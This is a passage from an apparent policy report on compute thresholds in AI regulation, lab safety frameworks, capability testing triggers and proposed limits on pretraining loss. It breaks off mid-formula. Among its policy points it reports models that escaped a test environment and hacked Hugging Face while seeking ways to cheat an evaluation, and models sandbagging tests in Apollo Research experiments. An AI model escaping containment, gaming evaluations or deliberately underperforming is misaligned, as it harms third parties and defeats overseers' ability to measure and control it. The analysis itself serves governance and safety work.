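As budgets rise, more models cross the threshold. Compute for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, or tenfold in about 20 months. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26.

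As a fixed compute threshold ages, it covers more models that have become ordinary and misses more new ones that reach the same capability with less compute. Regulators would have to raise the threshold to exempt the ordinary models and lower it to catch the efficient ones.

Efficiency gains that grow with scale complicate estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls, because small developers benefit less from them. If the gains in the MIT study by Gundlach and colleagues were spread evenly over ten years, a tenfold fall would take about 34 months at the scale of a notable 2023 model and 92 months at 10^16 FLOP.

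The same effect could apply to future methods. Suppose new methods give a tenfold gain at 10^26 FLOP, and the gain shrinks by a factor of 1.3 for each tenfold reduction in compute, as Tian and colleagues' formula implies for mixtures of experts. A developer working at 10^23 FLOP would get a gain of only about 4.6. If a developer working at 10^26 FLOP takes 27 months to get a tenfold gain, the smaller developer would need about 40 months.

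If the gain shrank by 1.9 each time, as it did for transformers over LSTMs, the small developer's gain would be about 1.5, and a tenfold improvement would take more than 13 years. This is an extreme case because most of the changes in the MIT study depended very little on scale.

On this account, the first concerning models that a threshold misses would be those trained with slightly less compute than it sets, by developers who can already afford large runs. Models trained with a thousandth of the threshold would take much longer to become a concern.

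But two other effects help small developers. Patel and Han's experiments suggest that careful data selection may help small models more than large ones. Distillation also lets a small developer benefit from methods that are only worthwhile at large scale, because the teacher model's developer has already used them. Methods that favor scale therefore put a small developer who trains from scratch at a much greater disadvantage than one who can distill from a strong open model.

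### Frontier models below 10^26

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that outsiders had overestimated the compute used to train the company's models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, and that some took considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relays a later clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining.

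This is more direct evidence about the threshold than any estimate of the pace of progress. It means a model at or near the frontier can fall outside California's definition even if its developer isn't trying to avoid it. Developers usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish acknowledged that disclosing it had a downside for Anthropic.

McCandlish concludes that compute tracks progress at the frontier less closely than people expected, because many recent gains came from better algorithms. As AI does more of the research on algorithms, capability could rise faster even if training runs grow little. McCandlish still considers compute an essential input to AI research, but wants regulation to consider what models can do and how much they speed up research, as well as the size of a single training run.

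The disclosure covers most models but not all. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could therefore still have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and perhaps Opus 5.5 as well. Nesov thinks several earlier Opus models are the most likely to fall below that threshold. If so, SB 53 still covers Anthropic's largest models but misses smaller ones that are close behind.

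Compute is also hard to verify from outside a company. Nesov had estimated that the Opus 4 models initially took about 3 × 10^26 operations, using 8-bit numbers. If those models used fewer than 10^26, the estimate was at least three times too high. Nesov now suspects several causes, including 16-bit training, a smaller model and less training text per parameter. A regulator with access to company records could make a much more accurate estimate, but the public and rival companies can't easily tell whether a given model is covered.

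backslashN draws a broader conclusion about proposals for international limits on AI. One of them, called Plan A, assumes that countries can safely share better algorithms because they would monitor every computing cluster large enough to make dangerous use of them. If frontier models need less compute than expected, more clusters are large enough. The cluster in the opening example, which sustains 4 × 10^18 operations per second, would take about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations but only 29 days to perform 10^25.

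Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. Suppose Fable 5 needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the methods that appeared in 2026 give a threefold gain in efficiency. A developer using those methods would need about 10^26 FLOP to match Fable 5, and more to match Fable 5.2. Both numbers are guesses, but if they are right, by late 2026 the California threshold was roughly equal to the compute needed to match Fable 5. Any further gain in efficiency would put a model of that capability below the threshold.

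### Incidents outside California's law

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on an evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and none of these incidents triggered California's SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI disclosed its own incident voluntarily.

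McCandlish cites the Hugging Face hack as a case that escaped regulation because the law relied on the 10^26 threshold. But *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports only that the state said the hack did not meet the law's "reporting threshold", which could also mean the required level of harm.

The text of SB 53 suggests that a lower compute threshold might not have been enough. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, but the law defines only four kinds:

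- someone gains access to a frontier model's parameters, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A hack that exposed data and hurt nobody would not meet the conditions involving death or injury, and it would probably cause less than $1 billion in damage. In that case, OpenAI would have had to report the hack only if the clause on deception applied, even if its models had used 10^27 FLOP.

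To address this gap, OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls". That would help with an escape during testing, whatever the compute threshold. But if the duty still applied only to frontier models, it would not cover efficient models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. SB 53 encourages developers of those models to report incidents but doesn't require them to.

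California's government answered with *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a set of recommendations from its Government Operations Agency. The governor's press release announcing them on 18 November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), says the state should set baseline standards for all AI companies. It also calls for wider incident reporting, state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

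If the Legislature applies these standards to every developer, a company could no longer avoid them by staying below 10^26 FLOP. A broader reporting rule could also cover hacks that cause no physical harm. The recommendations need legislation to take effect. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly after taking office in January.

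How much baseline rules would cost small companies depends on the details. Requiring every developer to report serious hacks would cost most of them little, because most would never have one to report. Independent testing at every stage could be expensive for a company with a few employees and a small model. Lawmakers may therefore still want a compute threshold to decide who must undergo the costlier tests, even if some basic duties apply to everyone.

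### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic called the 10^26 threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25 for models from large developers, according to IT之家. McCandlish says the change may affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do, so more of its models are likely to fall between the two thresholds.

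David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised the 10^25 threshold on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports him saying that the threshold is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading frontier models, so it would cover much less capable systems. He also argues that smaller companies and independent developers would find the costs harder to bear, which would help established companies.

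Sacks's figure of 10^27 FLOP is plausible for the largest training runs. They probably passed 10^26 in 2025, and if they kept growing about fourfold a year, they would be well on the way to 10^27 by late 2026. But the largest runs are a poor guide to how much compute a frontier model needs. If some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier took less than 10^26, then 10^25 is within a factor of ten of what they used. Some models above 10^25 will certainly be well behind the frontier, including Llama 3.1 405B from 2024, so Sacks is right that a 10^25 threshold would catch more than the most capable systems.

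The importance of the second objection depends on exemptions for small companies. SB 53 already divides frontier developers by annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies. The Assembly raised the dividing line from $100 million to $500 million to address opposition to the bill.

| Duty under SB 53 | Up to $500 million in revenue | Over $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | no | yes |
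| Publish a report with each new model | basic facts | basic facts and summaries of risk assessments |
| Send the state assessments of risks from internal use | no | yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | yes | yes |
| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | yes | yes |

If California lowered the threshold to 10^25 without changing these rules, a small company that crossed it would have to publish facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and report any critical incident, but it would not need a safety framework. If the lower threshold applied only to large developers, as in Anthropic's proposal, a small company between 10^25 and 10^26 would have no new duties. The objection about small companies is therefore much weaker for rules like these.

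This objection would be stronger against a federal law that required expensive testing from every developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI said that its new safeguards for training and evaluation caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes an executive who doubts that competitors could absorb such costs as easily as OpenAI. A revenue limit would protect the smallest competitors, but a company that grew past $500 million in revenue would take on all the duties at once while competing with companies many times its size.

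Exemptions also reduce what the threshold catches. A new company can raise billions of dollars and train a very capable model before it has much revenue. Under SB 53, it would have to report critical incidents but not publish a safety framework or summaries of its risk assessments. Exemptions based on revenue rely on the assumption that companies with little revenue don't build dangerous models.

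Even a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would miss some strong open-weight models. Based on the estimates in earlier sections, pretraining used about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP for Kimi K2, up to 4.3 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and roughly 8 × 10^24 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Later training would add to these figures, and a long reinforcement learning stage could push V4 Pro over the threshold.

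## Triggers for testing and safeguards against dangerous capabilities

The leading AI developers also have their own safety frameworks, which can apply to a model that no legal threshold covers. These frameworks use a testing trigger to determine when the company must examine a model for dangerous abilities, and a capability threshold to determine when stronger safeguards must be in place. For example, a company might test any model with four times the effective compute of the last one it tested, and tighten its security if the results show the model could help an amateur carry out a serious cyberattack.

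A more efficient architecture doesn't weaken a capability threshold, because the threshold depends on whether the model can help with an attack, however the developer trained it. But a model with that architecture can easily stay below a compute trigger, and the company may then never run the test that would reveal the dangerous capability.

### Effective compute in the early frameworks

Anthropic (2023) promised in its first Responsible Scaling Policy to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run. It would also test every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. If a model came close to the next danger level before the safeguards for that level were ready, Anthropic would pause training.

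Because models improve between tests, Anthropic aimed for a safety buffer of a factor of six. If a model would become dangerous at an effective compute of 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the tests should give a warning at 10^25. If a model is just below 10^25 when Anthropic tests it, the next test comes at about 4 × 10^25, which leaves a factor of 1.5 before the dangerous level.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) aimed for a test at every sixfold increase in effective compute. OpenAI's framework had separate rules on safeguards, which allowed the company to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and to develop it further only if that risk was high or lower.

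| Framework | Increase in effective compute | Other trigger | Time to grow that much |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | more than 2-fold | major algorithmic breakthrough | 3.4 months |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4-fold | every 3 months | 6.8 months |
| Google, 2024 | 6-fold | every 3 months of fine-tuning progress | 8.8 months |

The last column assumes that training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, as it has for notable models, and that efficiency improves 2.8-fold a year, the central estimate by Ho and colleagues, so effective compute grows about 11.5-fold a year. At that pace, Anthropic's three-month rule would trigger a test well before its fourfold rule would. The fourfold rule therefore mattered most for sudden jumps, such as a much larger training run or a new architecture.

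### What the newer versions use

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the factor of four but used it to decide which models needed a full assessment. A model needed one if its results on automated tests in risky fields improved as much as they would with four times the training compute, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Anthropic measured those improvements in calendar time because it had no metric for them. It called measuring effective compute an open research question and said it might replace that metric.

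Under the policy, Anthropic would act as though a model had crossed a capability threshold unless a full assessment showed that the model was far enough below it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a report on the risks of the company's models every three to six months. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an extra analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has analysed. If it decides that a model in internal use poses much greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it must publish one within 30 days. Both triggers depend on the company's judgement rather than on a fixed multiple of compute.

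The 2026 policy still uses the idea behind effective compute in its capability threshold for automated AI research. One way AI can cross that threshold is by helping to double the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold over a given period, for a combined factor of 9. At double the pace, the combined factor would be about 81 over the same period.

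Anthropic also changed its commitments on safeguards. It had committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The 2026 policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused, developers with weaker protections would set the pace.

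Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls for a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. For later versions, Google checks whether further training has produced meaningful new abilities or materially better performance, using factors such as the model's size, origin and general benchmark results. Google may also test more often if progress is fast enough to use up its safety buffer.

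OpenAI's 2025 *Updating our Preparedness Framework* set two capability thresholds. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on legal compliance, notes that the Preparedness Framework "does not depend on specific legal compute thresholds".

OpenAI, for example, relied on tests and expert assessments of what Astra could do when deciding whether the model had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that tests over the previous few days had left it unable to rule out that level. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, according to its *Path to Astra*. Given suitable tools and access, the model could discover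 new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without a human directing each step.

Moving away from fixed multiples makes the triggers harder to verify. An outsider with the right records could check whether effective compute had risen fourfold, but people can more easily disagree about whether a model is "significantly more capable". However, the old triggers were less precise in practice than they appeared, because effective compute is hard to measure.

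### A fivefold gain at unchanged compute

Suppose a developer's last fully tested model was a dense transformer trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The next model uses the same amount of compute with a new architecture, which small experiments suggest is five times as efficient. Its effective compute, with the old architecture as the reference, is

5 × (2 × 10^25) = 10^26 FLOP

| Trigger | Measured increase | Does it fire? |
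|---|---|---|
| 4-fold increase in raw compute | 1-fold | no |
| 2-fold increase in effective compute | 5-fold | yes |
| 4-fold increase in effective compute | 5-fold | yes |
| 6-fold increase in effective compute | 5-fold | no |

A trigger based on raw compute will never fire if the developer keeps its training runs the same size, however good the architecture is. The sixfold trigger also misses this model, although a sixfold safety buffer would just cover the jump.

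The developer also has to decide when to calculate the increase. If the gain is fivefold throughout the run, the new model passes the fourfold trigger after 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, when the run is 80% complete. On the cluster from the opening example, which sustains 4 × 10^18 operations per second, the whole run takes 58 days. A developer who waits until the model passes the trigger has 12 days left to prepare a full set of tests, while one who relies on the small experiments has all 58. The wait could be even longer in practice, because a model's loss is higher than its compute would suggest until the learning rate comes down near the end of the run.

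### Weak points in the measurement

If the developer infers effective compute from loss, a small error in the loss can cause a large error in the estimate. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated, the scaling law predicts a loss of about 1.901 for a well-balanced dense model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Four times the effective compute lowers the loss to 1.883, and five times lowers it to 1.880. An error of 0.003 in the measured loss could therefore stop the fourfold trigger from firing.

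The measured gain also depends on the reference method. If the developer compares the new architecture with a better-tuned version of the old one, the gain might be only threefold, which won't set off a fourfold trigger. For safety, the relevant comparison is with the model the company last tested, even if its training recipe was poor. Comparing each model only with its immediate predecessor can also miss large gains, since three successive threefold improvements make a 27-fold increase without setting off the trigger. Anthropic's 2025 policy avoided this by comparing each model with the last one that had a full assessment.

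Efficiency gains can also change with scale. Suppose the developer measured the fivefold gain in runs of 10^22 FLOP. If the gain grows by a factor of 1.3 with each tenfold increase in compute, as Tian and colleagues' formula implies for mixtures of experts, it will be about 12-fold at 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If it shrinks at the same rate, it will be about twofold, and the new model won't need a full assessment. The developer would need experiments at several scales to tell which is true.

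The largest omission is training after pretraining. Anthropic's 2025 definition covered improvements in a pretrained model, so it left reinforcement learning and tools to the six-month rule. From GPT-4o to o3, OpenAI's models gained 22 points on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. That gain is equivalent to 17 to 50 times more pretraining compute under the rough conversion used earlier, but the models' pretraining loss hardly changed.

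Those two models came out about 11 months apart. At a steady pace, the improvement would equal a 5- to 8-fold increase in compute every six months, more than the fourfold increase that the compute rule allowed between full assessments. Over three months, it would equal only a 2- to 3-fold increase. By this estimate, the three-month interval in Anthropic's first policy was short enough for later reasoning models, but the six-month interval was too long.

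### How a dangerous ability spreads

An efficiency gain also affects how long a dangerous ability stays with the developer who first reached it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of better algorithms and cheaper chips. More developers can afford to reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and each developer can reach a higher level with the same budget (the performance effect). Developers with the most compute therefore tend to reach new abilities first and can stay ahead while older abilities spread.

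Suppose a dangerous ability takes 5 × 10^25 FLOP with today's methods. The table shows how long developers with different amounts of compute would have to wait to reach it, at the central rate estimated by Ho and colleagues and at Scher's median catch-up rate.

| Developer's compute (FLOP) | Gain needed | Wait at 2.8-fold a year | Wait at 16-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | none | none | none |
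| 10^25 | 5-fold | 19 months | 7 months |
| 10^24 | 50-fold | 46 months | 17 months |

By the time the second developer catches up, the first can train a model that would have needed 5 × 10^26 FLOP with the original methods. The first developer still has a tenfold lead in effective compute, although both now have the dangerous ability. The waits would be shorter if chips got cheaper or the smaller developers raised their budgets, and longer if the new methods worked best at large scale.

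Defenders can use the whole wait to prepare only if somebody notices the ability when it first appears. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* makes a similar point, that responsible work at the frontier may leave time to build safety practices and defences before an ability spreads. If the first developer discovers the ability only after six months, defenders lose six of their 19 months at the slower rate and six of seven at the faster rate.

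Whether the remaining time is enough depends on the threat. A software company may fix a known flaw in days, though many users will take longer to install the update. Developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer. The performance effect may help if the leading developer uses its strongest models for defence, for example to find and fix flaws before others can exploit them. But the same models may have new dangerous abilities, and defenders then have to start preparing for those.

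Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that the largest developers should test for emerging risks and share what they learn, and that governments should prepare for dangerous abilities to become widely available. Their model describes developers who train AI systems from scratch. If the first developer releases its system's parameters, or somebody steals them, defenders may have no time to prepare. Distillation can also shorten the time they have.

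### Biological models and a single threshold

A rule that applies one compute threshold to every AI system can miss dangerous biological models. Some of these models train on protein or DNA sequences instead of ordinary text, and they use far less compute than the largest language models. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, therefore set the reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its general threshold.

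| Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| xTrimoPGLM (2023), proteins | 100 billion | 6 × 10^23 | 6 |
| ESM3 (2024), proteins | 98 billion | 1.1 × 10^24 | 11 |
| Evo 2 (2025), DNA | 40 billion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22 |

All three exceed the order's biological threshold, but even Evo 2 used less than a quarter of 10^25 FLOP and about a 45th of 10^26. The European guidelines would probably not treat them as general-purpose models either, because they produce biological sequences rather than language or images. Lowering the general threshold to 10^23 would cover them, but also Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and many other ordinary language models.

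The architectures that use compute best also differ between biology and language. *Sequence modeling and design from molecular to genome scale with Evo* (Nguyen, Poli and colleagues, 2024) compared several architectures on DNA, read one letter at a time. A modern transformer had the worst loss at every compute budget tested. The best designs relied mainly on long convolutions, which combine information across a sequence with fixed patterns of weights. A change that uses compute better on English text may therefore help by a different amount on DNA, or even hurt.

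Tests of biological models have mostly examined particular abilities and safeguards. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data, and they reported that the model predicted such sequences poorly. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black et al., 2025) found that further training could partly restore the missing ability. A test of the original release can therefore understate what a modified copy can do. The finding doesn't show that the model could help someone cause harm, which would also require laboratory skills and materials.

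Language models raise a different concern because they can explain procedures and help people without specialist training. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a 2025 benchmark of practical laboratory questions. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own fields. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with biological and similar weapons.

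Results with real people were less clear. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks. Of those with access to language models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and the models it used are now more than a year old.

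A separate threshold for biological models is therefore better than a single one for all systems, but it still measures risk only roughly. The order's wording, "using primarily biological sequence data", would also have excluded a model trained mostly on ordinary text with a smaller share of sequences. Such a model could receive as much biological training as Evo 2 and still be subject to the higher threshold.

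### Why tests still need a compute trigger

Capability tests measure danger more directly than compute does, but they can miss abilities a model has. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that nobody could put a true upper limit on what a generative model can do. Testers have to find good instructions, supply suitable tools and often train the model further before it shows its full ability. Google notes in its 2026 framework that other groups may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its own testers do.

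Chance also affects test results. In its 2023 autonomy tests, Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance (0.9^10) of failing all ten. Running many tasks reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't help if the testers lack a technique that would improve the model's results on all of them.

A model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In experiments Apollo Research published in 2024, models including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 read that high arithmetic scores would lead to the removal of that ability. Some then answered worse than they could. OpenAI listed sandbagging as a subject for further research in its 2025 framework update. Anthropic warns in its 2026 policy that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

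A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms on tests, can't change the number of operations used to train it, which the developer's own records show. It could lower the developer's estimate of effective compute if that estimate is based on test scores. Pretraining loss is less vulnerable to sandbagging because pretraining directly corrects a model that predicts text badly, but this measure leaves out the later training that has produced many recent gains.

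Tests can also come too late. OpenAI had already built Astra when it discovered that the model might have reached the Critical level. Safeguards that begin only after a bad test result also fail to protect outsiders during the test. The models that escaped and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so while OpenAI was testing them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company is revising its Preparedness Framework and that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute it needs.

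Developers know roughly how much compute a run will use before it starts, so they can have secure test environments and monitoring ready in time, even if the model turns out not to need them. This is the strongest reason to keep a compute trigger alongside capability tests. Heim and Koessler accept that effective compute and capability tests track risk better than raw compute, but both are harder to measure.

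They also recommended counting only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% of pretraining compute and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. That advice now works poorly for reasoning models, whose later training can take a much larger share. A trigger designed for current models would need to count reinforcement learning too.

A compute trigger also produces false alarms. GPT-4.5's enormous training run would have set one off, although the model scored lower than o3. A false alarm leads to tests that find nothing new, but these cost little compared with the training run. The more serious mistake is to assume that a model is safe because the trigger did not fire. In the worked example, the model with a fivefold gain used no more raw compute than its predecessor, so only a forecast based on small experiments or a test of the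 model itself could have revealed the difference.

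## Measures proposed to supplement or replace training compute

A compute limit applies to what goes into a model, so a developer with a more efficient architecture can build a more capable model without exceeding it. Other proposals would apply limits to how well the model predicts text, its test scores, the size of its developer, or the amount of computing the developer uses for research. Each can be tested against the previous section's example, in which a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as its last one, but uses a new architecture that makes each operation five times as effective.

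### A limit on pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. As Kaplan describes the plan, each company would commit not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Pachocki published OpenAI's own losses as a first step, though he acknowledged that they show competitors more clearly where the company stands.

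A loss limit automatically accounts for a better architecture, as long as the architecture improves pretraining. Under the scaling law used earlier, a well-balanced dense transformer trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP has a loss of about 1.901. If that were the limit, the developer with the fivefold gain would reach it after 4 × 10^24 FLOP and have to stop. Under a compute limit of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the developer could keep training until the loss fell to 1.880. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason. Much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently, which a compute limit does not measure.

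The difference could soon matter more. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks that a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

Developers can also forecast a large run's loss from smaller runs, so they would usually know in advance whether a model was likely to cross the limit. The forecast is less reliable for a new architecture, because the developer has no earlier large runs to check it against.

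### What OpenAI's loss curve shows

OpenAI's curve covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code. In an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the curve, which meet in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before that date and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. Because loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, the typical probability a model assigns to the correct token rises by about 2% a year at the slower rate and 17% at the faster one. METR later put the speedup at four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll.

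gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic explanation, that delayed work arrived all at once. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 came a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from the network behind GPT-6.2 Astra, enough time for another very large run. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary research and used computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly true, but considers it the default explanation and thinks METR should have included it.

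Anthropic's curve gives gw some support. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. The change is less clear than OpenAI's, perhaps partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was nearly flat. A backlog at OpenAI would produce that difference, but it can't explain why Anthropic's loss also began to fall faster, so something common to both companies may have contributed. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI's sample of text was small.

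How long a limit would last depends on which explanation is right. OpenAI's loss fell from 0.99 for GPT-3.5 in late 2022 to just under 0.80 four years later, an average of about 0.05 a year. If 2026 was a year of catching up and progress returns to that average, a limit set 0.03 below today's loss would take about seven months to reach. If loss instead falls by 0.156 a year, it would take ten weeks.

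### Objections to a loss limit

The first difficulty is comparing models from different companies, since a model that splits text into longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 1.0 per token, for a total of 250. Another splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.2, for a total of 240. The second model has the higher loss per token but predicts the passage better. Dividing each total by the number of bytes and by ln 2 gives 0.361 and 0.346 bits per byte, which correctly ranks the second model ahead.

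The result of that calculation still depends on the test text, so Patel and Han compared their models on benchmarks instead. In Magic's comparison with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the estimated efficiency gain varied sixfold depending on the text. Using a broad mixture of texts may reduce this dependence. Ivanov tested open models on three mixtures (web text, code and miscellaneous material) and found that losses on the three correlated strongly, though the correlation was sometimes weaker between individual datasets.

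Larsen, Lifland and Westover work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants to slow frontier AI development. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), they think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set, but they worry more about cheating. Researchers normally want a low loss, but a company near a limit would want a high one, and it could easily make a model look worse than it is. For example, a model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has an infinite loss on any text containing that letter, but it can still be extremely capable.

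An auditor would notice that, but smaller distortions would be harder to spot. Suppose a developer makes its model assign a probability of one in a billion to a thousandth of the tokens in the test text. Each of those tokens would have a loss of 20.7, and together they would add about 0.02 to the average loss. Even at OpenAI's fast 2026 rate, that would hide nearly seven weeks of progress. Larsen and colleagues say that auditors might need to read the training code and data, and to train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. Some cases would be ambiguous. For example, a company might train its model to predict several tokens at once and get a worse score on predicting the next one.

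Kaplan also objects that a loss limit is easy to game, but his main concern is that it ignores reinforcement learning. The jump from GPT-4o to o3 came with almost no change in loss. Companies unable to lower their loss would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Larsen and colleagues think later training alone could plausibly turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. Such a system could then help build more capable models despite the limit.

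Ivanov found that the ECI of open models rose about half as fast at a fixed loss as it did overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds elsewhere, a limit on loss could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the figure would apply directly to the leading companies, especially once a limit gave them a reason to concentrate on later training.

A new architecture can also change how capable a model is at a given loss. Sparse models can match a dense model's loss but be worse at mathematics, and a model with a fixed-size memory can match a transformer's loss but fail to look up details. A looped transformer could instead be more capable than its loss suggests, because it passes text through the same layers several times, which may let it do more reasoning without writing anything down. Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written satirical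 summary of a LessWrong post, describes GPT-6 Astra as reportedly looped. The model scored about 6.6 standard deviations above what the losses of earlier models predicted on one benchmark of unwritten reasoning. This is weak, second-hand evidence, but such a result would mean that a loss limit set with ordinary transformers was too loose for looped ones.

Another problem is that companies could keep discovering better methods that a limit stops them from using. At the growth rates used earlier, a company could train with 11.5 times the effective compute when a one-year limit ended. Under the scaling law, this would remove 35% of the reducible loss in one step. Larsen and colleagues add that the unused methods could leak to companies that had not agreed to the limit.

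Both sets of critics see some value in the measure. Kaplan says loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He published Anthropic's curve and offered to work on shared measures. Larsen and colleagues support even a simple loss limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance. They argue that a delay has value even if some of the lost progress is made up later, and that companies could amend the standard as loopholes appear. They would support the limit much more strongly if it also restricted progress in pretraining algorithms.

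### Capability scores as legal triggers

Testing the finished model captures the fivefold gain directly, because the test measures performance regardless of how the developer achieved it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest that the US government measure frontier models with an index such as the ECI, ideally including private benchmarks, which are harder to game. A legal trigger only has to establish whether a model is above a certain level, so it can work even though nobody knows how much real ability one ECI point represents, or whether that amount is the same at 130 as at 170.

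But benchmarks lose their power to distinguish between models as scores approach 100%. In the ECI, the expected score on a benchmark follows the curve

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

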